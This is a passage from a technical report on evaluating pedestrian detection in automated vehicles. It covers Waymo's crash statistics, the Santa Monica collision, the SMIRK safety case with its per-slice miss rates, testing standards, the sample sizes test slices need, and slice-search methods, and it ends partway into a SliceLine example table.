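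Automakers also responded quickly to another new test. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in a harder test of braking for other vehicles. Less than a year earlier, only three of the first ten vehicles tested had done so. The quick improvement shows that the technology was within reach, but a maker could raise its score just as quickly by tuning the software to the test.

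The improvement from 0% to 60% in AAA's test is useful evidence because a different organisation ran the test on a different track. But AAA's night scenario closely resembles one in the IIHS test, in which an adult crosses in the dark in front of a car travelling at 25 mph. A car tuned to the IIHS test would probably also do well in AAA's.

The clothing study is a better check because it kept the familiar crossing but changed something carmakers had no reason to expect. The Forester had the highest night rating and performed well with almost every outfit. The CR-V had the second-highest rating, advanced, but on an unlit road it slowed for the dummy in black only when its high beams were on, and it never slowed for reflective clothing. Its rating also counted lower speeds, high beams and a pedestrian walking along the road, which could have made up for this weakness. The Forester's rating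 therefore reflected a much more general ability than the CR-V's. The CX-5 had no night rating, so its failures are not evidence for or against tuning.

A carmaker can also raise its night score with better lighting. IIHS adjusts the score for cars that switch to high beams automatically, and high beams raised the CX-5's speed reduction for the dummy in black from 30% to 68%. This also helps pedestrians on empty, unlit roads, but it helps less in traffic, where the car has to use low beams.

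A tester could make narrow tuning less rewarding by also running tests with unannounced clothing, walking speeds and body shapes. The published conditions would still give makers a clear target, and the difference between the two sets of results would show how well a car's performance carried over to the unannounced conditions. This would require more runs, and makers might object to being judged on conditions they could not prepare for, but drivers and pedestrians also encounter conditions that are not on a published list.

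Crash records would show most directly whether the ratings measure more than the ability to pass the test. If they do, cars rated good should hit fewer pedestrians at night than cars rated poor. IIHS (2025) says the value of a good pedestrian rating compared with a poor one "has yet to be established". IIHS has made that comparison for headlights, and vehicles with a good visibility rating have 23% fewer pedestrian crashes at night than those with a poor one.

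## Waymo's crash record and its move to winter cities

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs a driverless taxi service. It is the only American operator of driverless cars that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, and had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in about 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, which makes its rate 93% lower.

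Waymo's crash record is the strongest evidence that a deployed automated driving system can protect pedestrians. It reflects the performance of the whole system, including lidar, radar, braking and the choice of speed, so it does not give the miss rate of Waymo's pedestrian detector. A car that drives cautiously can avoid a person it detected late, or the person can step out of the way.

### How Waymo estimates the human figure

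Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It counts every crash that involved contact with its car and an alleged injury, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways.

Some districts are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each district by the share of its own miles driven there, just as a tester can reweight the recall of each test slice. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

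Waymo marks the pedestrian result as statistically significant. If the human figure of 93 is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 84% to 97%, given chance variation in a count of seven. The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain, particularly because people may report pedestrian injuries more often than other injuries. Without the correction, the human figure would be about 63 and the reduction 89%, so the conclusion does not depend on the correction.

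Waymo's researchers published the method in two peer-reviewed papers. The first, by Kusano and colleagues (2024), covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes of all kinds. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Waymo's summary. Waymo's mileage has since grown almost fivefold, and the reduction has barely changed.

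The comparison is with the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes statistically.

### Checks by other researchers

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS, used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers. They reduced 1,692 federal crash records from 2021–2024 to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred with the automation switched off, which left 736. For each one, they judged from the company's written account whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree on the final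 coding.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that passed this test, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure of 82%, although the two figures cover different periods. The IIHS summary gives no separate figure for pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 15% of the pedestrian crashes in the federal reports were serious enough that someone might have reported them, so a separate estimate would depend on very few cases.

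The check is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the operators wrote the crash accounts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the written accounts and compared the results with the coded fields in the same reports. The model classified 7.5% of crashes with a recorded injury as too minor for a police report because the accounts did not mention the injury. It also recognised only seven of the 26 crashes in which the points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but IIHS's researchers relied on the same kind of text. Waymo's count of injured pedestrians avoids this problem because it mainly uses the coded injury field.

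Insurance claims provide another check because they do not depend on police reports. A study of 25.3 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference, even though many newer cars have automatic emergency braking. The study does not separate claims by pedestrians from other injury claims.

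Jang found no passenger on board in 52% of driverless crashes, which left fewer people who could be hurt. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that caused an injury. They do not affect the pedestrian figure, because pedestrians are outside the car.

### Where Waymo drove those miles

The table gives Waymo's mileage and its rate of crashes with any reported injury in each area.

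| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between areas than the human benchmark does, so each reduction depends mostly on the benchmark. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% for police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. In Austin, it found a rate 4% higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample. Its benchmark did not adjust for Waymo driving more in particular districts. The IIHS analysis also counted minor crashes and covered earlier years, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

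Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute said the consistency across locations supports the conclusions, in a comment that Waymo (2026) published. Atlanta is good evidence of that consistency because it was a new city for the fleet, and the reduction in injury crashes was already 86% after 5.4 million miles. However, at the fleet-wide benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about three pedestrian injury crashes over the distance Waymo had driven in Atlanta by June, too few for a useful comparison.

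More than half of Waymo's miles come from Phoenix and Los Angeles, two of the driest large cities in the United States. Waymo publishes results by city, crash type and severity, but not by weather or light. It attributes this to a lack of data on human driving. Public estimates of human mileage are annual averages, so they do not show how many miles people drove at night or in rain. Waymo could still publish its own miles and crashes by weather and light, which would at least show how much it drove in each condition.

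### What the average reveals about night and rain

The low total limits how badly the cars can have done in any common condition, since at worst all seven crashes happened in the same one. The table compares those seven with the number of crashes human drivers would have had in that condition if it accounted for different shares of their total of 93.

| Share of human crashes in the condition | Expected human crashes | Waymo's result if all seven happened there |
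|---|---|---|
| One half | 46.5 | 85% fewer |
| One third | 31 | 77% fewer |
| One tenth | 9.3 | 25% fewer |
| One twentieth | 4.7 | 51% more |

If a third of the human crashes happened in the dark, Waymo's cars must have had at least 77% fewer crashes in the dark than human drivers, apart from chance variation. Waymo runs its service around the clock, so its record includes night driving. The average is much less informative about heavy rain or fog, which may account for a twentieth of human crashes or less, and it gives no information about conditions in which the cars did not drive.

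Jang, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In most situations the automated vehicles were less likely to crash, but at dawn and dusk their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent. The study covered several operators, included driver-assistance systems and was not limited to pedestrian crashes, so it does not show that Waymo's cars have trouble at dusk, but it does give Waymo a reason to publish its results by time of day.

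### Snow

Waymo writes that the cities in its data do not have appreciable snowfall, so both its own figures and the human ones include almost no driving in snow. The 93% reduction therefore does not show whether Waymo's cars are more or less safe than human drivers in snow.

In 2025 Waymo announced that it would bring its service to three much colder cities: Denver, Detroit and Minneapolis. It had begun testing cars in Michigan's winter weather in 2017, with people behind the wheel. The five cities in the safety data don't include any of these three, or Nashville, which has some snow and ice in most winters and where Waymo extended its service area in October 2026.

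Waymo is also changing its sensors. Its sixth-generation system, designed for a wider range of weather, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, while the fifth generation has 29 cameras and five lidars. Waymo usually combines all its software and hardware versions in one crash rate, because dividing the miles would make the estimates less certain. Driving in a new, snowy city with the new system would differ from most of the existing record in both weather and sensors.

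Snowflakes can cause false lidar echoes, as the weather research found, and snow can cover lane markings and sensors. Pedestrians may walk in the road because snow has blocked the sidewalk. Even a car that detects them perfectly needs more room to stop on snow. If packed snow cuts the available deceleration from 8 to 2 metres per second squared, the braking distance from 25 mph grows from about 8 metres to 31. To stop within the original 8 metres, the car would have to drive at 12.5 mph.

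Waymo would need a long time to establish its crash rate in snow. The human benchmark is about 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. If the human rate were the same in snow, Waymo would have to drive about 11 million miles in snow without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it did better than human drivers. That is more than its total mileage in Atlanta by June 2026. Until Waymo had driven that far in snow, most of the evidence would have to come from closed-road tests and simulation.

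Actuaries face the same problem when they set a price for a risk with little history of its own. They often use a credibility weight $Z$ between 0 and 1:

$$r = Z\,r_{\text{new}} + (1 - Z)\,r_{\text{old}}$$

At first $Z$ is small, so the estimate $r$ stays close to the old crash rate. As miles accumulate in the new conditions, $Z$ grows and $r$ moves toward the new rate. The method is reasonable if the old conditions resemble the new ones, but for the first winter in Minneapolis it would rely mostly on a rate from cities without snow.

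A combined crash rate could also hide a problem after the service starts. Suppose 1% of the fleet's miles are in snow, and pedestrian crashes per mile are five times as frequent there as elsewhere. The overall rate would rise by only 4%, or from 7 crashes to about 7.3. People outside the company would notice only if Waymo reported snow miles and crashes separately.

Waymo can avoid some of the risk by suspending service, which keeps the cars within their operational design domain. In December 2025, it paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area during a flash flood warning. A suspension protects pedestrians from the driverless cars, but it also removes the worst weather from Waymo's mileage, while the human figures still include people who drove through the storm. This matters little in Phoenix, but in a city with long winters, readers would need to know how many hours service was suspended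 and under what conditions. The system must also recognise when the weather becomes too bad mid-trip and find a safe place to stop.

### The collision in Santa Monica

The best-known collision between a Waymo car and a pedestrian happened on a dry road in clear daylight, so weather was not a factor. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a car with no one on board struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The collision is presumably one of the seven in Waymo's data, which include the Los Angeles area.

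According to Waymo, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. If so, the detector worked, and the case would have counted as a success in a test slice of children in daylight scored one image at a time. Research models do, however, miss children more often than adults.

The first reports described a child running from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA gave the same account when it disclosed its investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a different account in its preliminary findings, which draw on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got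 out of the fifth on the side away from the Waymo car, then crossed quickly between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban stopped in front of it.

The hazard in the first version is a badly parked vehicle that hides a pedestrian, but in NTSB's version it is an ordinary line of traffic from which a passenger may get out at any moment. A developer whose scenario slice includes only parked vehicles would not test for the second hazard.

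The Waymo car hit the girl with the area around its right headlight. She was coming from its left, so she had almost crossed in front of it, and the car might have missed her if it had arrived a fraction of a second later.

Waymo's figures also allow an estimate of how much slower the car would have needed to be. By the braking formula used for the track tests, a car that braked equally hard from the same place would have stopped before reaching her if its initial speed had been less than

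$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

An impact speed below 6 mph would raise this limit slightly. By Waymo's own account, then, driving 2 mph slower would probably have been enough to avoid hitting the girl. This estimate assumes she would have appeared at the same distance from the car.

The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. The published figures do not establish whether the car had exceeded the 15 mph limit moments earlier, though Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it probably had. A car leaving the slower zone at 15 mph could accelerate gently, at about 0.7 metres per second squared, reach 17 mph within 9 metres, and still have 3 metres left for braking.

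Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The comparison helps in judging how quickly the car reacted, but the model starts the human driver at the car's speed. A careful person might already have slowed down on seeing the school, the children and the queue. Others would have driven faster than 17 mph, since the limit was 25.

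On 28 January, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of this earlier decision, PE26001, to examine whether the car had been cautious enough so close to the school at drop-off time. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, so it already had information about where it was.

A requirement for such scenes would have to cover speed as well as detection. As in fog, the car should drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which a person might appear. If a child appears 4 metres ahead, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 15 mph or less. On packed snow, where it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the limit is about 8 mph. Driving this slowly past every line of cars would make the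 service impractical, but a rule for streets next to a school at drop-off time would delay trips only slightly.

As of early September 2026, the NTSB was still investigating all aspects of the collision and had not determined a probable cause. Its account was preliminary, and it intends to issue recommendations to prevent similar crashes.

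## SMIRK: a safety case with results for each test slice

A developer often has to judge whether a car is safe in new conditions before it has a crash record in them, as Waymo does before its first winter in Minneapolis. A safety case presents that judgement as a structured argument that the system is safe for a stated use. The main claim is supported by narrower claims, and each of those by evidence such as test results or design reviews, so a critic can see which step to dispute.

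In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. They believed it was the first fully open safety case for such a machine-learning component. They linked most of their test slices to written requirements, but their numerical limits on missed pedestrians depend only on distance from the car. Two of the slices fail if those limits are applied to each slice separately.

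### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK is a driver-assistance system, so the driver remains responsible. A simulated radar tracks objects ahead and estimates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a person, a "safety cage" checks the result using a second neural network, which compares the image with the training data, and simple rules, such as the rule that pedestrians do not fly. SMIRK brakes at full power only if the detection passes these checks.

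Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, no other traffic and the sun overhead. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Night, rain, low sun and parked cars are outside the domain. The requirements cover only upright people, which leaves out wheelchair users.

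### Requirements and simulated data

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The table gives the team's main numerical limits and the results of the final test.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
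| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone raised too many false alarms, and the cage corrected this. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the cage met every requirement, but the last row contradicts them. In their list of requirements, 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss. Their results table allows 3% of sequences to have more, and SMIRK's 2.3% meets only this looser limit.

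The sequence limit is the stricter of the two limits on misses. A detector that missed 7% of images at random would have two or more misses in about 4% of five-image sequences. The figures in the first two rows are also calculated over all images, including the few without a pedestrian. When only images with a pedestrian are counted, the detector alone found 99.9% of the pedestrians within 80 metres.

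SMIRK also had to place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position and process at least ten images a second. It met both requirements. Its largest error was 13 centimetres, and it took at most 52 milliseconds to process an image.

The simulator supplied all the images. Eight human figures each appeared in 616 scenarios, which varied the figure's speed, angle and distance as it crossed the road or walked along it. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing instead.

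The team divided the figures so that none appeared in more than one dataset. The development data had two men and a woman in ordinary or office clothes, and the internal test had another man and woman. The final test used a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The detector had not been exposed to any child or road worker before this test, which was run by engineers from a company that had not helped develop it.

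### The AMLAS method

The argument follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed at the University of York. It provides patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages:

1. The developer defines the component's role and the hazards it could cause. For SMIRK, these are missed pedestrians and ghost braking.
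2. The developer turns the hazards into requirements for the model, such as the limit on misses within 50 metres, and has others review them.
3. The developer specifies and collects data that match the requirements. SMIRK's data had to cover distances from 10 to 100 metres and every type of pedestrian in its domain.
4. The developer trains the model and checks it on the internal test data.
5. Independent testers check the model on data that played no part in its development.
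6. The developer puts the model into the whole system and tests that system in its domain.

Each stage ends with a written argument that cites its evidence. For example, the claim that SMIRK's detector is adequate depends on the claim that it meets the limit on misses, which depends on the final test results. Those results support the claim only if the test data represent the domain, so the argument also cites the data checks from stage three. AMLAS calls for 34 documents or other pieces of evidence in total, and even SMIRK's narrow domain produced a large safety case.

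The method cannot guarantee that the limits are strict enough. The 93% limit comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than from an acceptable number of injuries. Borg and colleagues then checked by simulation that it was adequate for SMIRK.

### Results for each slice

Borg and colleagues chose some slices for technical reasons, such as distance, and others for fairness. The table shows the share of pedestrian images in each slice of the final test in which SMIRK missed the pedestrian.

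| Slice | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208,884 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 92,028 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 58,267 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 149,617 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the image | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Male | 69,292 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Female | 69,291 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Children | 69,301 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

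People partly outside the image were by far the most likely to be missed. They are entering or leaving the camera's view, which in these scenarios happens only near the car, so the 7% limit for people within 50 metres should apply to them. SMIRK exceeds that limit even without the cage. The team expected this weakness and recorded it in a log of known faults, but still concluded that SMIRK met the requirements.

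Children seem to be the next worst group, but more than nine in ten of the misses in that group happened beyond 80 metres, where no limit applies. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the child in less than 1% of images. Borg and colleagues considered children the most troublesome slice. They checked that slice separately and found that SMIRK met the limits.

They did not make the same check for the male slice, which has a low overall miss rate but fails at close range. The cage rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were of the male figure. Since the three figures moved through the same scenarios, about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres should show him. SMIRK therefore missed him in almost 9% of those images, compared with a limit of 7% and an average of 3.4% over all three figures.

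The "male" label is also misleading. The only man in the final test was the road worker, and the cage probably rejected him because his work clothes differed from those in the training data. In the internal test, the man wore business casual clothes, and the cage made almost no difference to the male slice. A team that took the label literally might look for a gender bias and miss a problem with clothing. Outsiders can see this only because Borg and colleagues published their counts.

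### Rejecting unfamiliar input

The network in SMIRK's safety cage is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The team trained it on the development figures, so it should rebuild similar people accurately and unfamiliar objects badly. If $x_i$ are the $N$ original pixel values and $\hat{x}_i$ the rebuilt ones, the error is

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

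SMIRK rejects the detection if $e$ is above 0.004. Because each scenario contains only one object, SMIRK then rejects that object in every later image as well.

The choice of input limits what the cage can recognise. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the autoencoder could not pick out cubes and cones. The team then gave it only the area inside the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. This worked for the cubes and cones, but the cage no longer received the rest of the scene. It was also unreliable at very short range, so the team switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres.

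The cage can only reject detections, so it cannot find a person whom the detector missed. In the final test, it removed 307 false alarms within 80 metres and 2,762 correct detections, or about nine for every false alarm. The ratio would probably be better on a real road, because 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian, and a car's radar would pick up many more objects that are not people.

Borg and colleagues accept some missed pedestrians because a driver can still brake for a person whom SMIRK misses, but has almost no chance to counteract unnecessary emergency braking. This argument is reasonable if the driver is watching the road, but in a driverless car nobody could brake for a pedestrian whom the system wrongly rejected. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) examines the opposite design, in which the car stops whenever the monitor finds something unusual.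 This protects unfamiliar pedestrians but makes unnecessary stops more likely.

SMIRK's two main requirements also conflict. One requires it to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios, and the other requires it to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. A rare kind of pedestrian may resemble the training data no more than a traffic cone does. If SMIRK's domain included wheelchair users and its training data did not, the cage could reject a wheelchair user the detector had found.

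Newer research treats such checks as one kind of evidence among several. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews techniques for detecting unfamiliar input, lists caveats for engineers who adopt them, and discusses where each could support a safety argument, from development to use on the road. For a cage like SMIRK's, a developer would need separate results for familiar people, rare people and objects that are not people, because a single accuracy figure would combine useful rejections with dangerous ones.

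### Simulation and later work

The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians on a collision course. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Better detection could not have prevented this, because the car had too little room to stop. SMIRK never braked for a cube, cone, sphere or pyramid.

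These results apply only to the simulator. Apart from moving clouds, the scenes contained only what the team had programmed, so the detector had few chances to mistake a signpost or a bush for a person. Every pedestrian gave the same radar signal, and the simple objects all gave another, cruder signal. Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits and cite their earlier finding that similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in two simulators.

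SMIRK's detector is now several versions old, so the project is more useful as a worked example than as a guide to current performance. Its data are still in use, and *PCICF* (2025) extends them with groups of up to three people walking one behind another. The paper describes the original data as insufficiently representative of city crossings because each scene has only one pedestrian.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a similar braking system to study requirements. It treats failures caused by a pedestrian's size, clothing, light or weather as mismatches between what people expect, what the designers assume about the domain and what the system does. SMIRK's road worker fits this description because the designers included road workers in the system's domain but trained its safety cage on images without any.

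### Building the slices

A developer can start by listing every condition the operational design domain allows and every kind of person the car may meet there. For a taxi service that runs at night, the list might include unlit streets, heavy rain, children, wheelchair users and road workers in reflective clothing. Each condition needs a definition that two annotators would apply the same way, such as a rainfall rate or a light level in lux.

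The list should also include conditions just outside the domain, because rain can get heavier and daylight can fade during a trip. Performance can change abruptly at such a boundary. SMIRK missed 0.6% of children within 80 metres and 24% of those farther away. In slices outside the domain, the developer may require the system to recognise the condition and slow down or stop, rather than drive normally.

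Before testing, the developer sets a limit for each slice and writes down how to calculate the result. Otherwise, the developer might choose a limit that the system already meets. The limits can differ between slices, since a car needs to detect people earlier on a fast or wet road. Each limit should cover the distances at which a miss matters, because an average over all distances made SMIRK's results for children look worse than those for the road worker.

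The test recordings must stay out of training, along with any other recordings of the same people and places. The developer should still train on wheelchair users, but not the ones in the test. If the developer studies the test failures to improve the system, the next test needs new recordings.

Finally, the developer decides in advance what happens if a slice fails. The developer can delay the release or narrow the domain, for example by excluding heavy rain or lowering the maximum speed. Excluding a group of pedestrians from the domain would not protect them, because the car could still encounter them on public streets. If the system fails for children or wheelchair users, the developer would have to fix it, slow the car down enough to make up for late detection, or keep the car off streets where they may appear.

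### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, a long-standing standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards caused by faults. ISO 21448 covers hazards in a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Uber's software in Tempe would be an example of the second kind, since it discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history as it was programmed to.

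Under ISO 21448, as Borg and colleagues describe it, the developer identifies the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and changes the system if the risk is unreasonable. The developer then tests the known hazardous scenarios and looks for unknown ones. Test slices mainly help with known hazards, and finding slices that nobody thought to label requires other methods. The standard leaves each company to decide how to collect the evidence and to argue that it is sufficient.

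UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would not apply to SMIRK. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but sets no pass mark for detecting pedestrians.

The newest of these four documents is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard. According to ISO, it covers how to derive safety requirements, how to judge whether data are complete, and what evidence an assurance argument needs. It has separate clauses on designing thresholds, analysing the safety of datasets and re-evaluating the argument periodically after release. In March 2026, ISO abandoned a proposal for a Part 2, which was to contain general requirements.

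These documents give a developer good reasons to build test slices, but the developer still chooses most of the numbers. A safety case can therefore follow the recommended process and still contain limits that are too lenient or apply only to an average. An assessor needs to examine each limit as well as the process.

### How many encounters a slice needs

An encounter here means one meeting between a car and a person, however many images the camera records. If a system misses a share $p$ of people, the chance that it misses nobody in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $p$, a test without any misses must be long enough for this chance to be at most 5%:

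$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This requires 59 encounters for a miss rate below 5% and 299 for one below 1%. Even if the detector had found all 50 wheelchair users in the invented test set near the start of this report, that would not quite have supported a miss rate below 5%.

Retesting makes a pass weaker evidence. A system with a true miss rate of exactly 5% has about a 5% chance of passing the test of 59 encounters. If a developer tries ten such versions, each on new people, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%, so the developer needs to report every attempt.

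Successive images of the same person are not independent. If each encounter contributes $m$ images and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, $n$ images are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. SMIRK's 69,292 images in the male slice come from 616 scenarios, or about 112 images per scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 1,200 independent images. Even these all show the same road worker, so they reveal little about how SMIRK would respond to another.

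Comparisons between two slices need larger samples still. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, who trained detectors on clear daytime images, Faster R-CNN's recall for people fell from 0.592 in clear weather (4,242 people) to 0.529 in fog (238 people). The 95% interval for the difference is

$$(R_1-R_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{R_1(1-R_1)}{n_1}+\frac{R_2(1-R_2)}{n_2}}$$

This gives a loss of 0.063 ± 0.065, or from about zero to 0.13. The true interval is wider because people in the same image share the same fog and light. If this cut the effective size of both samples by a third, the margin would grow to ±0.08. The detector's loss at night was 0.20, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.24 before any such correction, so the night result is much more certain. To reduce the margin for fog to ±0.03, Mahin and colleagues would have needed about 1,400 people in fog, roughly six times as many as they had.

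When deciding whether to release a system, a developer should compare the worse end of the interval with the limit. If the limit for a slice is 5% misses and the interval runs from 2% to 9%, the test has not shown that the system meets the limit.

### The growth in the number of cells

Testing every combination of conditions quickly increases the number of encounters needed. Five kinds of weather, three light levels, six types of road user and four distances make 5 × 3 × 6 × 4 = 360 cells. At 59 encounters per cell, the test needs 21,240 encounters, and at 299 per cell it needs 107,640. Adding a condition with two values, such as whether the person is at a crosswalk, doubles these numbers.

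One encounter can cover all four distances if the car records the person as it approaches. This reduces the first figure to 5,310 separate encounters, of which 885 must involve wheelchair users. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, a car would have to pass about 885,000 pedestrians to encounter 885 wheelchair users. Most of those encounters would be in ordinary weather and daylight, so staged tests are the only practical way to fill the rarer cells.

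Requiring no misses in any of the 360 cells would also block nearly every system. Even a system that missed 0.1% of people would fail about 21 cells by chance, on average. A fairer rule allows one miss in 93 encounters per cell, which still supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The same system would then fail one or two cells on average. The test would need 33,480 encounters if each encounter counted toward only one cell. The developer could retest failed cells with new encounters under a rule set in advance.

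Borg and colleagues faced the same growth when they tested the whole SMIRK system. Their six conditions for pedestrians, including appearance, speed and crossing angle, gave 2,430 combinations. They reduced these to 25 scenarios with pairwise testing, which selects scenarios so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. But 25 scenarios cannot include all 30 pairs of six appearances and five angles, and the published list has no scenario in which the road worker walks straight towards the car.

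In the larger example, 30 well-chosen cells would cover every pair of conditions, for a total of 1,770 encounters at 59 per cell. But pairwise testing can miss combinations of three conditions, such as a child in the rain at night. The tester has to add the most dangerous of these by hand, using crash records and failures in earlier tests.

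## Methods that search for weak slices

A list of test slices covers only the conditions someone thought of in advance. SMIRK's team had no slice for clothing, so the safety cage's rejections of a road worker appeared in the results for men. Search methods look through the test results for weak groups that nobody listed. Some search over labels that describe each person, and others group similar images without labels. A related method predicts a detector's recall in a new place from its results elsewhere.

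### Searching over labels

The simplest search uses a table with one row for each pedestrian in the test set. The last column records whether the detector missed the person, and the others hold labels such as weather, light, distance and type of road user. Any combination of labels defines a slice. Ten labels with three values each allow about a million slices, because a slice can fix each label at one of its three values or leave it open.

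Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, ranked slices by a score that weighs their error against their size:

$$\text{score} = a\left(\frac{e_S}{e}-1\right)-(1-a)\left(\frac{n}{n_S}-1\right)$$

For a pedestrian detector, $e_S$ is the miss rate in the slice, $e$ is the overall miss rate, $n_S$ is the number of people in the slice and $n$ is the number in the whole test set. The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the miss rate counts relative to the slice's size. The whole test set scores zero, and SliceLine returns only slices that score above zero.

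SliceLine starts with single labels and adds one label at a time. An extra label can only make a slice smaller, and it cannot increase the number of misses. If the test set contains too few children, SliceLine can skip every narrower slice of children, such as children in rain. It is therefore guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices without checking every combination. On a table with 192 million rows, it searched combinations of up to six labels in under 45 minutes on a computer cluster.

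The table applies the score to the invented test set of 10,000 pedestrians, which had an overall miss rate of 6.1%. The weight is 0.95, the value used in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments.

| Slice | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Error term | Size penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
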